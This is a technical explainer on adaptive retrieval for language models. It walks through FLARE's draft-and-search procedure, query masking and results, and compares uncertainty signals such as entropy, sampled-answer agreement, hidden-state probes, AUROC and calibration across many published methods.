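*In-Context Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (Ram, Levine and colleagues, 2023) searched every four tokens, using the last 32 tokens as the query. This lowered the smallest GPT-2 model's perplexity on Wikipedia articles from 37.5 to 29.6. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the average loss per word, so lower is better. Searching more often lowered it further, but four tokens was a compromise because each search takes time to run the retriever and reprocess the model's input with the new passage in front. RETRO, an earlier model with retrieval built into its architecture, searched every 64 tokens.

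The query length was also a compromise. A very short query leaves out the context, and a long one gives too little weight to the most recent words, which are usually the best predictors of what comes next.

These measurements somewhat overstate how well the schedule works. The model was predicting articles that people had written, so the query never contained the model's own mistakes, and the next four tokens were nearly always about the same subject as the last 32. Answers to multi-hop questions change subject more abruptly. Jiang and colleagues' prompt includes a worked example about whether Kurram Garhi and Trojkrsti are in the same country. The answer first places Kurram Garhi in Pakistan and then turns to Trojkrsti. Using the first sentence as the query returns more about Kurram Garhi, when the model needs information about Trojkrsti.

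Ram and colleagues suggested that a system could save a lot of time by searching only when a model predicts that a search is needed. FLARE bases this prediction on the answering model's own probabilities.

### FLARE step by step

1. The program searches with the user's question, and the model drafts the first sentence with the resulting passages in its input.
2. For each later sentence, the model writes a draft $\hat s_t$ without any retrieved passages. In practice it generates 64 tokens, and the program keeps the first sentence and throws the rest away.
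3. The program looks up the probability that the model gave to each token of the draft. If every one is at least $\theta$, the draft becomes part of the answer.
4. If any token falls below $\theta$, the program turns the draft into a query and sends it to the retriever.
5. The model writes the sentence again, this time with the new passages in its input. The new version $s_t$ goes into the answer without a second check.
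6. The program returns to step 2 until the answer is complete.

As a formula, the rule in steps 3 to 5 is

$$y_t=\begin{cases}\hat s_t & \text{if every token of }\hat s_t\text{ has probability}\ge\theta\\[2pt] s_t=\text{LM}([D_{q_t},\,x,\,y_{<t}]) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

At $\theta=0$ a draft sentence never triggers a search, and at $\theta=1$ almost every one does. Jiang and colleagues chose the value using separate development questions, settling on 0.4 for one of their test sets and 0.8 for the others.

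FLARE fits the definition of active retrieval because its draft depends only on the input and the text so far. It searches with a guess at the next sentence, whereas the scheduled methods search with the previous one.

A threshold of 0.8 is strict, because a single token below it triggers a search. Suppose each token in a 20-token sentence has a 95% chance of clearing the threshold, independently of the others. The whole sentence then passes only 36% of the time ($0.95^{20}$), and longer sentences pass less often. A token can also have a low probability because there are several good ways to phrase something. The rule assumes that low probability indicates missing knowledge. Jiang and colleagues justify this by citing evidence that large models are well calibrated, meaning that their probabilities roughly match how often they are right.

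### Turning the draft into a query

The idea of searching with invented text is slightly older than FLARE. *Precise Zero-Shot Dense Retrieval without Relevance Labels* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2022) introduced HyDE, in which a model writes a hypothetical document in response to a query and a retriever finds real documents with similar embeddings. The invented document may contain false details, and HyDE relies on the embedding to filter them out. FLARE mostly uses BM25, which has no such filter, so Jiang and colleagues had to deal with false details before the search.

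The paper's example is a draft that reads "Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania", but he attended the University of Delaware. The probabilities below are invented, and each word counts as one token.

| Token | Probability | Below $\theta=0.8$ | Below $\beta=0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joe | 0.97 | | |
| Biden | 0.99 | | |
| attended | 0.55 | yes | |
| the | 0.93 | | |
| University | 0.85 | | |
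| of | 0.98 | | |
| Pennsylvania | 0.31 | yes | yes |

Two tokens fall below $\theta$, so the program searches. It has two ways to write the query:

- **Masking.** The program deletes every token with a probability below a second threshold, $\beta$. Here that leaves "Joe Biden attended the University of", which can match a passage about his education without favoring the wrong university.
- **Generating a question.** The program picks out each run of tokens below $\beta$ and asks a second model, gpt-3.5-turbo, for a question that the run would answer. If the doubtful run is "the University of Pennsylvania", the question might be "Which university did Joe Biden attend?" A draft with several doubtful runs produces several questions, and the program merges their search results into one list.

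In the table, "attended" has a low probability only because the model might have written "studied at" or "graduated from". Its probability is below $\theta$, so it would have started a search by itself, but above $\beta$, so it stays in the query. A factual error can stay in the query for the same reason. If "Pennsylvania" had a probability of 0.6, it would still start a search but remain in the query.

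### When the draft is wrong

A query that names the University of Pennsylvania favors passages that mention both Biden and the university. Many such passages exist because he held an honorary professorship there after his vice-presidency. With one of them in its input, the model is more likely to write "Pennsylvania" again. The program doesn't check the rewritten sentence, so the mistake enters the answer and every later sentence builds on it. In that case, searching makes the error harder to remove than not searching would have.

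An early error in a draft can also lead to others because the model writes from left to right, as Jünger, Lovelace and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Augmenting Retrieval for Diffusion Language Models*. Each token's probability depends on the tokens before it, so after a wrong first name, the matching surname may be almost certain. Masking would then delete the first name but leave the surname in the query.

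In experiments on ordinary search queries, adding a draft answer to the query helped less when the model didn't know the answer, and sometimes did harm. Abe, Takeoka and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Query Expansion Fails for Unfamiliar and Ambiguous Queries*, had Llama 3 8B write a short passage answering each query, then added the passage to the query. They sorted the queries by whether the model could answer them correctly and measured the results with nDCG@10, a score out of 100 that is higher when relevant passages come near the top of the first ten results. With BM25 on a set of web searches, the added passage raised the score by 4.0 points for queries the model could answer and lowered it by 1.1 for those it couldn't. On Natural Questions, it raised the score by 9.4 and 7.4 points respectively. A draft can help even when the model doesn't know the answer, presumably because the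 rest of the passage contains useful vocabulary.

Yoon, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?*, found something similar when they used model-written documents to find evidence for checking claims. The documents consistently improved performance on claims for which they contained something that the true evidence supports. Drafts work best as queries when the model already knows the facts. This is a problem for FLARE, which searches with a draft only when the model seems unsure of it, and so tends to select sentences where the model doesn't know the facts.

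Most unsupported words in a draft probably do little damage, though. In *Tracing and Taming Hallucinated Terms via Subsequence-Association Filtering and Breadth-Aware Selection*, Jaiswal, Uprety and Tiwari (2026) counted the terms in model-written drafts that no relevant document supported. They found 57.5 per query with HyDE and 27.8 with a similar method. Their own method reduced the number to 4.3, but the quality of the search results hardly changed. However, one wrong name probably matters more in FLARE's single-sentence query than in these passage-length drafts.

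### Results on a 2023 model

FLARE involves no training. Jiang and colleagues ran it in April 2023 on text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from the GPT-3.5 family that they could use only through an API. The results describe how that model behaved with thresholds tuned to it.

They tested FLARE on up to 500 questions from each of four datasets, with a few worked examples in the prompt. 2WikiMultihopQA is the multi-hop set that includes the Versus question. StrategyQA, from which they used 229 questions, has yes/no questions that take some general knowledge and a little reasoning, such as whether a pear would sink in water. ASQA has ambiguous questions, for which a good answer covers each possible meaning, and they also ran a version with a hint about what was ambiguous. In WikiAsp, the task is to summarize a topic under given headings. FLARE searched Wikipedia with BM25 for the first three datasets,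 and used Bing with Wikipedia pages removed for WikiAsp.

The researchers reimplemented the rival methods with the same model and retriever, so that only the timing of the searches and the queries differed. Scores are exact match except on WikiAsp, where they come from an automatic measure of factual consistency.

| | 2WikiMultihopQA | StrategyQA | ASQA | ASQA with hint | WikiAsp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
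| No retrieval | 28.2 | 72.9 | 33.8 | 40.1 | 47.1 |
| One retrieval | 39.4 | 68.6 | 40.0 | 43.2 | 52.4 |
| Every 16 tokens | 43.2 | 71.2 | 39.9 | 43.7 | 51.8 |
| Every sentence | 39.0 | 71.0 | 39.9 | 44.7 | 52.6 |
| Question decomposition | 47.8 | – | – | – | – |
| FLARE | 51.0 | 77.3 | 41.3 | 46.2 | 53.4 |

FLARE's clearest gain is on 2WikiMultihopQA, where it scored 11.6 points more than a single retrieval. Its lead over question decomposition, in which the model writes sub-questions and searches for each, is only 3.2 points. A score near 50 on 500 questions has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so that lead could be due to chance. But FLARE, unlike question decomposition, doesn't need worked examples with sub-questions written by hand for each kind of task.

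On StrategyQA, retrieving once made the model worse. It answered 167 of the 229 questions correctly without retrieval, 157 with one retrieval and 177 with FLARE. The harm rate of a single retrieval was therefore 4.4 points higher than its rescue rate. This is plausible for questions like the one about the pear, since the model has most of the knowledge it needs and a loosely related Wikipedia passage may only distract it. FLARE's net gain of ten questions over not searching is encouraging but too small to support a strong conclusion.

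On ASQA without the hint and on WikiAsp, FLARE beat a single retrieval by about one point. Jiang and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to these tasks being open-ended, which makes the answers harder to write and to score.

### Better queries or better timing

FLARE changes both when the program searches and what it searches for. Further experiments on 2WikiMultihopQA help to separate the two. Jiang and colleagues had the program search for every sentence, so that timing played no part, and used a complete sentence as the query. The score rose from 39.0 with the previous sentence as the query to 48.8 with a draft of the next sentence. The same change added 3.4 points on ASQA with the hint.

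Using more of the answer as the query didn't help either. When the program searched on a schedule, the score was 43.2 with the last 16 tokens as the query, 43.6 with the last 32, 40.0 with the last 48 and 39.0 with the whole answer so far.

Masking added a little more:

| Masking threshold $\beta$ | Exact match |
|---|---|
| 0 (whole draft) | 48.8 |
| 0.2 | 49.8 |
| 0.4 | 51.0 |
| 0.6 | 50.6 |

The best masking setting adds 2.2 points, or 11 questions out of 500. Masking helps, as the Biden example suggests, but only slightly, and unmasked drafts already worked well. Generated questions did about as well as masked drafts. They scored 46.2 against 45.7 on ASQA with the hint, and both methods scored 53.4 on WikiAsp.

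Drafting ahead therefore accounts for nearly 10 of the 12 points by which full FLARE beats searching with the previous sentence. Choosing when to search seems to have added little accuracy on this set. Raising $\theta$ made the program search more often, but the score leveled off once it was searching for about 60% of sentences. Skipping the other 40% reduced the number of searches but did not improve the answers.

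Timing mattered more on StrategyQA, where accuracy fell once the program searched for more than half of the sentences. Jiang and colleagues conclude that searching for 40–80% of sentences usually works well, but the upper part of that range lowers accuracy on StrategyQA, so a developer still has to choose $\theta$ for each task.

Later experiments with open models support this division. In *DRAGIN*, Su, Tang and colleagues (2024) found that FLARE's queries worked better than those used in scheduled searches, but its timing was no better than a schedule. In *QuCo-RAG*, Min, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that FLARE as a whole did worse than a single retrieval on three sizes of OLMo 2.

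### Prompting the model to write search calls

Jiang and colleagues also tried a version of FLARE closer to Toolformer, in which the model writes its own search calls. They couldn't fine-tune text-davinci-003, so they explained the format in the prompt. The prompt starts with three short texts containing search calls, including Toolformer's example about the flag of Ghana. Eight multi-hop questions with step-by-step answers follow, and the prompt ends with an instruction to combine searching with step-by-step answering. When the model writes a call, the program runs it, puts the passages in front of the question and deletes the call from the answer.

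This version scored 42.4 on 2WikiMultihopQA, three points better than a single retrieval but well below question decomposition (47.8) and the version that searches with drafts (51.0).

The model did not search often enough on its own, so the researchers added 2.0 to its raw score for the opening square bracket, which begins a search call. This multiplies the odds of that token by $e^2$, or about 7.4, so a probability of 5% becomes 28%. Toolformer needed a similar adjustment.

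Too many calls also interrupted the reasoning and made the answers worse, so the program blocked the opening bracket for the next few tokens after each call.

Jiang and colleagues also report that the queries were unreliable. The prompt may be part of the reason. Its three search examples each involve one simple fact, and none of its eight multi-hop examples contains a search, so the model never sees a query that builds on an earlier step. The examples for question decomposition do show such queries, which probably explains much of that method's lead. Drafting avoids the problem because the model only has to continue its answer, which it already does well, and the program creates the query.

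### Where FLARE did not help, and what it costs

Jiang and colleagues report that FLARE gave no significant gain on two further data sets, Wizard of Wikipedia and ELI5. Wizard of Wikipedia consists of conversations in which the replies average about 20 tokens. That is often a single sentence, so there is little reason to search more than once. ELI5 asks for detailed explanations in answer to open-ended questions, and neither FLARE nor a single retrieval did significantly better on it than no retrieval. Jiang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that such answers are hard to tie to retrieved text and hard to score. FLARE therefore helps mainly with answers that are long enough to need several facts and specific enough to be clearly right or wrong.

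FLARE limits the number of search calls by searching for only some sentences, but it still takes extra computation because the model drafts every sentence and writes many of them twice. For example, an answer might have four sentences of 25 tokens each, two of which need a search. If every draft and rewrite runs to 64 tokens, the model generates 384 tokens for a 100-token answer. Stopping at the end of each sentence would reduce this to 150. Generating questions adds calls to a second model.

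New passages also add some less obvious computation. A model normally stores its intermediate calculations for the text it has already processed, so it only has to process the next token. Those calculations are valid only while the earlier text stays the same. FLARE puts each new set of passages at the front, so in a simple implementation the model has to process the question and the whole answer so far again after every search.

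Whether the saved search calls make up for this depends on the price of a search. Jünger and colleagues timed several methods on 2WikiMultihopQA, using Qwen2.5-7B and a BM25 index on their own machine:

| | Exact match | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|
| One retrieval | 44.5 | 0.74 |
| Every 10 tokens | 53.6 | 0.80 |
| Every token | 58.8 | 1.26 |
| FLARE | 46.6 | 1.47 |

FLARE was the slowest of the four, even though one of the others searched after every token. A local BM25 search takes so little time that skipping one saves almost none, whereas writing a sentence twice is slow. The index was also small and held only the passages supplied with the test set, which made frequent searching safer as well as faster. With a commercial web search that charges for each query, searching after every token would be far too expensive, and FLARE's smaller number of searches would matter much more.

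## How well models can tell what they do not know

FLARE searches when a drafted token has a low probability, but token probability is only one of several possible signals of missing knowledge. To use any of them as a trigger, the program computes a score and searches if the score crosses a threshold. The score is useful if the threshold mostly separates questions the model would get wrong from those it would get right.

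Researchers usually measure how well a model can tell what it does not know with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Suppose a model's two wrong answers score 0.9 and 0.6, and its two right answers score 0.7 and 0.2. The wrong answer has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs, so AUROC is 0.75. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and scores that rank every wrong answer above every right one give 1.

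### How popular the subject is

The signal that takes the least compute is the number of monthly views of the Wikipedia page for the question's subject, which can be looked up without running the model. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen and colleagues tested this signal on PopQA, their set of about 14,000 questions built from 16 templates, such as "Who was the director of" followed by a film title. The logarithm of page views had a correlation of about 0.4 with correct closed-book answers for GPT-3, but only about 0.1 for a model with 1.3 billion parameters.

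Their method searches when the subject's popularity is below a threshold, which they chose separately for each template to give the best accuracy on development questions. Here are five invented questions about film directors:

| Monthly page views | Closed-book | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | wrong | right |
| 900 | wrong | right |
| 3,000 | wrong | wrong |
| 20,000 | right | right |
| 150,000 | right | wrong |

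Never searching gets two right, always searching gets three, and a threshold of 10,000 views gets four. Other templates need different thresholds. For questions about which country a place is in, accuracy didn't rise with popularity, probably because models could often guess the country from the name.

The best system reached 46.5% on PopQA with GPT-3, 5.3 points more than any method that treated all questions alike. It combined Contriever with GenRead, in which the model first writes a background document from memory, so part of this result is due to GenRead. Larger models benefited most. GPT-3 searched on only 40% of questions when paired with BM25, while small models searched on almost all of them because they had little reliable knowledge.

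PopQA suits page views as a signal unusually well because each question names one subject and the subjects range from famous to obscure. *LLM-Independent Adaptive RAG* (Marina, Ivanov and colleagues, 2025) tested page views with Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary question sets. On TriviaQA, the page-view classifier searched on 15% of questions and scored 63.2, slightly below the 63.6 for never searching. On HotpotQA, it searched on 94% and scored 41.0, the same as always searching.

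### Probability, entropy and attention

FLARE looks only at the probability of the token the model wrote. Entropy shows how widely the model spread its probability over the whole vocabulary $V$:

$$H_i=-\sum_{v\in V}p_i(v)\log p_i(v)$$

Suppose the model gives the token it writes a probability of 0.5. If a single alternative has the remaining 0.5, the entropy is 0.69, using natural logarithms. If 50 alternatives have 0.01 each, the entropy is 2.65. FLARE's rule treats these two cases the same, although the model is much less certain in the second.

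To score a whole answer, a program can take the mean or the maximum of the token entropies. If 19 tokens each have an entropy of 0.1 and one doubtful name has 2.0, the mean is about 0.2, but the maximum is 2.0.

Like a low probability, high entropy may reflect only a choice of wording. DRAGIN, by Su and colleagues, tries to ignore such cases by combining entropy with attention. Attention is the set of weights that determine how much the model draws on each earlier token when it processes a new one. DRAGIN's score for token $i$ is

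$$S_i=H_i\cdot a_{\max}(i)\cdot s_i$$

where $a_{\max}(i)$ is the highest attention weight that any later token gives to token $i$ in the model's last layer. The factor $s_i$ is 0 for very common words such as "the" and 1 for all others.

Invented numbers for the draft in which Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania show how the scoring works. If "attended" has an entropy of 1.5 and the highest attention weight it gets from any later token is 0.1, its score is 1.5 × 0.1 = 0.15. If "Pennsylvania" has an entropy of 1.6 and a highest weight of 0.5, its score is 0.80. With a threshold of 0.6, only "Pennsylvania" triggers a search. The program then cuts the answer off at that token, builds a query from the earlier words to which the token gave the most attention, and lets the model continue with the new passages.

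To test timing alone, Su and colleagues gave every method the same query, the last complete sentence the model had written. They used IIRC, whose questions come with texts that leave out some of the necessary information. With Llama 2 13B, exact match was 18.7 with DRAGIN's timing, 17.1 with a search after every sentence and 12.8 with FLARE's timing. But a single retrieval with the original question scored 19.6, so on this set searching repeatedly lowered the score even with the best timing. DRAGIN did better on HotpotQA, where it used its own queries and scored 31.4, against 26.3 for a single retrieval. It isn't always selective about when to search. On StrategyQA it made 4.8 searches per question, compared with 4.9 for searching after every sentence.

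### Agreement among sampled answers

If the software picks tokens with some randomness, a model's answers may differ when it is asked the same question several times. They should be much the same if the model knows the answer. One measure of this consistency is the share of answer pairs that agree. If three of five answers name Gianni Versace as the founder of Versus and the other two name two different people, three of the ten possible pairs agree, so the score is 0.3. A measure called lexical similarity works this way but gives partial credit for shared words.

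This fails when a model keeps repeating the same mistake. Rowen, which Ding, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieve Only When It Needs*, introduced, therefore compares answers across languages or models:

1. The model rewrites the question in six ways and answers each version in English.
2. It translates the six versions into Chinese and answers them again.
3. It judges whether each English answer means the same as its Chinese counterpart.
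4. The program searches if too few of the six pairs agree.

The score is

$$Z=\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}C(P^j,P_T^j)$$

where $P^j$ is the $j$-th English question with its answer, $P_T^j$ is the Chinese version, $k$ is 6, and $C$ is 1 if the two agree and 0 otherwise. If four pairs agree, $Z$ is 0.67. Another version compares the model's English answers with a second model's, and a hybrid adds the two scores together.

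The hybrid raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on StrategyQA from 61.4% to 75.6%. It correctly judged whether answers were unreliable 73.0% of the time on StrategyQA, but only 59.0% of the time on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. A misconception common in English may well be common in Chinese too, and a second model may have learned it from similar text.

### Internal activations

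Two answers can mean the same thing but share few words, so it is hard to measure agreement from the text. *SeaKR* (Yao, Qi and colleagues, 2024) compares the model's internal activations instead. Each layer of a model produces a hidden state, which is a long list of numbers, for every token it processes. SeaKR generates 20 continuations and takes the middle layer's hidden state at the token that ends each one.

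Call these lists $h_1,\dots,h_{20}$. SeaKR builds a table of their dot products, called the Gram matrix, with entries $G_{ij}=h_i\cdot h_j$, and computes its determinant. The determinant is close to zero when the lists are nearly the same and larger when they point in different directions. For just two lists of length 1 with a cosine of $c$ between them,

$$\det G=\det\begin{pmatrix}1&c\\c&1\end{pmatrix}=1-c^2$$

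A cosine of 0.99 gives 0.02, and a cosine of 0.5 gives 0.75. The published scores are negative, which suggests they are logarithms. SeaKR searches when the score is above −6, a threshold Yao and colleagues chose using a sample of Natural Questions.

In one SeaKR example, the question is whether Alejandro Jodorowsky or Philip Saville lived longer. Llama 2 7B drafts the wrong birth date for Jodorowsky, 7 July 1929, with an uncertainty score of −4.4, so SeaKR searches. It then adds each of the three retrieved passages to the input in turn and keeps the one that gives the lowest uncertainty. The search engine's top passage is about a film Jodorowsky couldn't fund, and the score barely changes, to −4.37. The second passage gives his real birth date, 17 February 1929, and lowers the score to −4.91, so SeaKR uses that one.

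Deciding when to search contributed little to SeaKR's results. When Yao and colleagues made it search at every step, exact match fell from 31.4 to 29.0 on 2WikiMultihopQA, from 27.4 to 26.8 on HotpotQA and from 25.6 to 25.4 on Natural Questions. With 500 questions per set, differences this small could be due to chance. Replacing the 20 hidden states with a simple entropy score lowered scores by 0.8 to 1.4 points.

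A probe, a small classifier trained on examples to predict whether the model's answer will be right, is a way to use hidden states that takes less compute. It needs only one pass through the question. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on trivia questions, using the hidden state from before the model had written anything. On models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, the probes predicted correctness better than the models' stated confidence did. They also worked on other sets of factual questions, but much less well on mathematics.

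*Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) found that small neural networks did better than linear probes on all three models it tested, with the best results from layers near the middle. A probe might only learn which wording goes with errors. To test this, *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) trained a classifier only on the words and lengths of the questions and answers. Its AUROC was between 0.564 and 0.585 on three related predictions, including whether the model's second answer was right, so wording alone is a weak predictor.

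Probes can also assess search results. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), a probe on a single layer classifies the passages as supporting an answer, conflicting with each other, or containing too little information for the model to answer. Its accuracy was as high as 0.91.

### Thirty-five methods on the same questions

Most of these methods come from papers that used different models and prompts. *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues, 2025) compared 35 of them, eight recent systems and 27 general uncertainty scores. It tested them all with Llama 3.1 8B, a BM25 index of Wikipedia and the same 500 questions from each of six datasets. One of the datasets is SQuAD, whose questions were written by crowd workers about Wikipedia paragraphs they were given.

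The table gives the percentage of outputs that contain the reference answer. For model calls and searches per question, it gives the range across the six sets. The last row is for an ideal gate, a system that searches exactly when it needs to. Its figures come from Marina and colleagues, who used the same setup.

| | Natural Questions | SQuAD | TriviaQA | 2Wiki | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | Model calls | Searches |
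|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrieving | 44.6 | 17.6 | 63.6 | 31.8 | 28.6 | 10.6 | 1 | 0 |
| Always retrieving | 49.6 | 31.2 | 61.0 | 37.4 | 41.0 | 10.0 | 1 | 1 |
| FLARE | 45.0 | 23.8 | 64.8 | 42.4 | 37.2 | 9.0 | 2.1–5.1 | 1.4–4.1 |
| DRAGIN | 48.0 | 29.8 | 66.6 | 45.6 | 43.0 | 13.4 | 4.1–6.3 | 2.1–3.2 |
| Rowen (two languages) | 49.4 | 19.6 | 65.6 | 44.4 | 35.4 | 10.4 | 28.7–42.1 | 7.1–9.5 |
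| SeaKR | 40.6 | 26.8 | 65.6 | 39.8 | 42.4 | 11.8 | 9.9–14.6 | 1.0–2.4 |
| Maximum entropy | 50.6 | 31.2 | 65.0 | 37.6 | 41.4 | 10.0 | 1.2–2.0 | 0.2–1.0 |
| Lexical similarity | 51.2 | 31.8 | 64.6 | 37.6 | 41.0 | 10.0 | 1.2–2.0 | 0.2–1.0 |
| Ideal gate | 60.8 | 36.0 | 73.6 | 50.0 | 46.0 | 16.4 | 1.4–1.9 | 0.4–0.9 |

Rowen needs about 29 model calls for even the simplest questions, and its hybrid version needs 53 to 80. It is less accurate than a single retrieval on three of the six datasets, although the gap on Natural Questions is tiny. The scoring method also favors its long answers. On Natural Questions, these often contain the reference answer but almost never match it exactly, so its exact-match score is 0.2%.

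The reported call counts for lexical similarity are probably too low. On Natural Questions, the method is listed as making 0.58 searches and 1.6 model calls per question. That covers one call to answer and another after each search, but not the extra answers the method samples. A count this low is correct for entropy, which the program can compute from a single answer.

Adaptive retrieval with these simple scores works best on TriviaQA. Using maximum entropy, the system searched on 22% of the questions and scored 65.0, four points more than always retrieving and 1.4 more than never retrieving. The advantage over never retrieving may not be real, because the standard error is about two points and Moskvoretskii and colleagues reported the best of five classifiers for each score.

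The same score triggered a search for 99% of the questions in HotpotQA and all of those in MuSiQue, so the results on both datasets match those of always retrieving.

The ideal gate's figures help to explain this. It searches on exactly the questions that the model gets wrong closed-book, such as 55% of Natural Questions. Its lead over never retrieving is therefore the rescue rate, and its lead over always retrieving is the harm rate:

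| | Wrong closed-book | Rescue rate | Harm rate | Maximum entropy's gain over always retrieving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 36.4 | 10.0 | 12.6 | 4.0 |
| HotpotQA | 71.4 | 17.4 | 5.0 | 0.4 |
| MuSiQue | 89.4 | 5.8 | 6.4 | 0.0 |

On HotpotQA, retrieval corrects more than three answers for every one it makes wrong. Skipping searches therefore raises accuracy only if the gate can identify questions where searching is more likely to hurt than help, which requires a very accurate score. On MuSiQue, the model is nearly always wrong, so a classifier that always predicts a wrong answer is right 89% of the time. That classifier never skips a search, although never searching would have used fewer resources and been slightly more accurate.

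Even the ideal gate, which searches whenever the model would otherwise be wrong, wastes many searches because it doesn't account for whether the retriever will find anything useful. On HotpotQA it searches on 71% of questions, but only 17.4% of all questions benefit. *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering* (2026) trains a probe to predict how much retrieval will improve or worsen the answer.

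### Good answers without self-knowledge

Moskvoretskii and colleagues also measured how well each method's score predicted whether the model's closed-book answer was right. These are the AUROC values:

| | Natural Questions | SQuAD | TriviaQA | 2Wiki | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLARE | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| DRAGIN | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
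| Rowen (two languages) | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| SeaKR | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Lexical similarity | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.59 |

DRAGIN gave some of the best answers on the three multi-hop sets, but its uncertainty score was no better than chance at predicting which questions the model could answer. Its answers were good because it searched two or three times on every question, whether or not the model needed help. IRCoT, which searches after every reasoning step without measuring uncertainty, did about as well, with 45.4 on 2WikiMultihopQA, 43.8 on HotpotQA and 13.8 on MuSiQue. Across all the methods, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC was −0.02.

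This comparison is a little unfair to DRAGIN and FLARE, whose scores are meant to find a doubtful point within an answer rather than to judge the whole question. Rowen's figures are hard to interpret because every question is counted as one the model can answer, even though the system made at least seven searches per question.

SeaKR has the best AUROC on Natural Questions, SQuAD and TriviaQA, but it does worse than chance on 2WikiMultihopQA. One possible reason is that a multi-hop answer depends on several facts, and a single hidden state at the end may contain little information about any one of them.

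### Ranking and calibration

AUROC measures ranking: whether wrong answers get higher uncertainty scores than right ones. Calibration is a different property: of the answers that a well-calibrated model gives with 70% confidence, about 70% are right. The usual measure is expected calibration error, which *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) also uses. The researcher sorts $N$ answers into bins $B_1,\dots,B_M$ by confidence and compares the accuracy in each bin with the average confidence:

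$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Suppose two models each get half of their answers right. Model A gives a confidence of 0.9 to every right answer and 0.8 to every wrong one, so its confidence ranks every right answer above every wrong one, but its calibration error is 0.45. Model B gives 0.5 to every answer, so its calibration error is zero, but its confidence can't be used to tell right answers from wrong ones.

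A search threshold depends most importantly on good ranking, meaning that the model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. With a threshold of 0.85, Model A searches on exactly the questions it would get wrong, while no threshold works for Model B. Finding the right threshold for Model A requires questions with known answers. Calibration matters when a developer has to set the threshold without them. For example, if answers with retrieval are right 70% of the time, a developer might reasonably have the model search whenever its confidence is below 0.7, but Model A would never search because its confidence stays at or above 0.7 even when it is wrong.

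SeaKR's ranking on TriviaQA was the best in the table, with an AUROC of 0.78, but it saved no searches because SeaKR searched on every question with the original paper's threshold of −6. Moskvoretskii and colleagues tried other thresholds and kept −6 because it gave the best results.

Thresholds also carry over poorly from one set of questions to another. When Moskvoretskii and colleagues trained the classifiers for the uncertainty scores on one set and tested them on another, accuracy usually fell by less than 4% in relative terms, but the number of searches changed much more and usually rose.

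The confidence that models state in words is also miscalibrated. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models reported 88% confidence on average. In one set of tasks graded by difficulty, they were overconfident on the hardest tasks and underconfident on the easiest, where they reported 80.5% confidence but were right 92.0% of the time. If such a model searched whenever its stated confidence fell below a fixed threshold, it would search too often on easy questions and too rarely on hard ones.

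### Models that reason at length

Newer models often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, and the evidence is mixed on whether this improves self-knowledge. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* found that the stated confidence of reasoning models tracked their accuracy more closely than that of other models. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) compared reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same size and architecture on longer outputs. Reasoning raised precision by 78.2% and improved calibration error by 60.8%, but it lowered AUROC by 23.3%. Calibration improved because the models were right more often, which brought their accuracy closer to their high confidence. The lower AUROC means that confidence is worse at separating wrong answers from right ones, which makes it a less useful trigger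 for search.

A model's stated confidence and the agreement among its sampled answers predict correctness better together than either does alone. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) measured this on mathematics problems with different numbers of samples. From the fewest samples to the most, AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.81 for stated confidence and from 0.71 to 0.79 for agreement. The combination reached 0.84 with few samples and 0.88 with many. But sampling a reasoning model several times takes a lot of compute, and results on mathematics may not carry over to factual questions.

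*When to Retrieve During Reasoning* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) describes a combination of checks that takes less computation and runs while the model is still reasoning. A small classifier divides the reasoning into steps of about 127 tokens each. At the end of each step, the program prompts the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 and checks how clearly the collection covers the names in that step. For important steps, it also compares three alternative continuations. The method adds about 8% to the computation.

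Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.83 on models with open weights. Some commercial models don't allow a program to interrupt their reasoning with a question, so Guo and colleagues trained a substitute that reads only the text of the step, which had an AUROC of 0.71. On MuSiQue, the full system had an F1 score of 71.2 with 1.8 searches per question, while IRCoT scored 65.4 with 3.4 searches. Some of the gain may come from the queries, because Guo and colleagues also trained the component that writes them.

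### Confident mistakes

All the signals that come from the model measure how confident it is in an answer, not whether the answer is still true. Suppose a model has learned who runs a company, and that person resigned last week. The model's weights and the user's question are the same as they would be if she had stayed, so its token probabilities, sampled answers, attention and activations are the same too. A program that uses these signals to decide when to search will therefore make the same decision in both cases, whatever threshold it uses. Page views do respond to events, but news of her resignation sends people to her Wikipedia page, which makes a program that searches only for less popular subjects less likely to search when it needs to.

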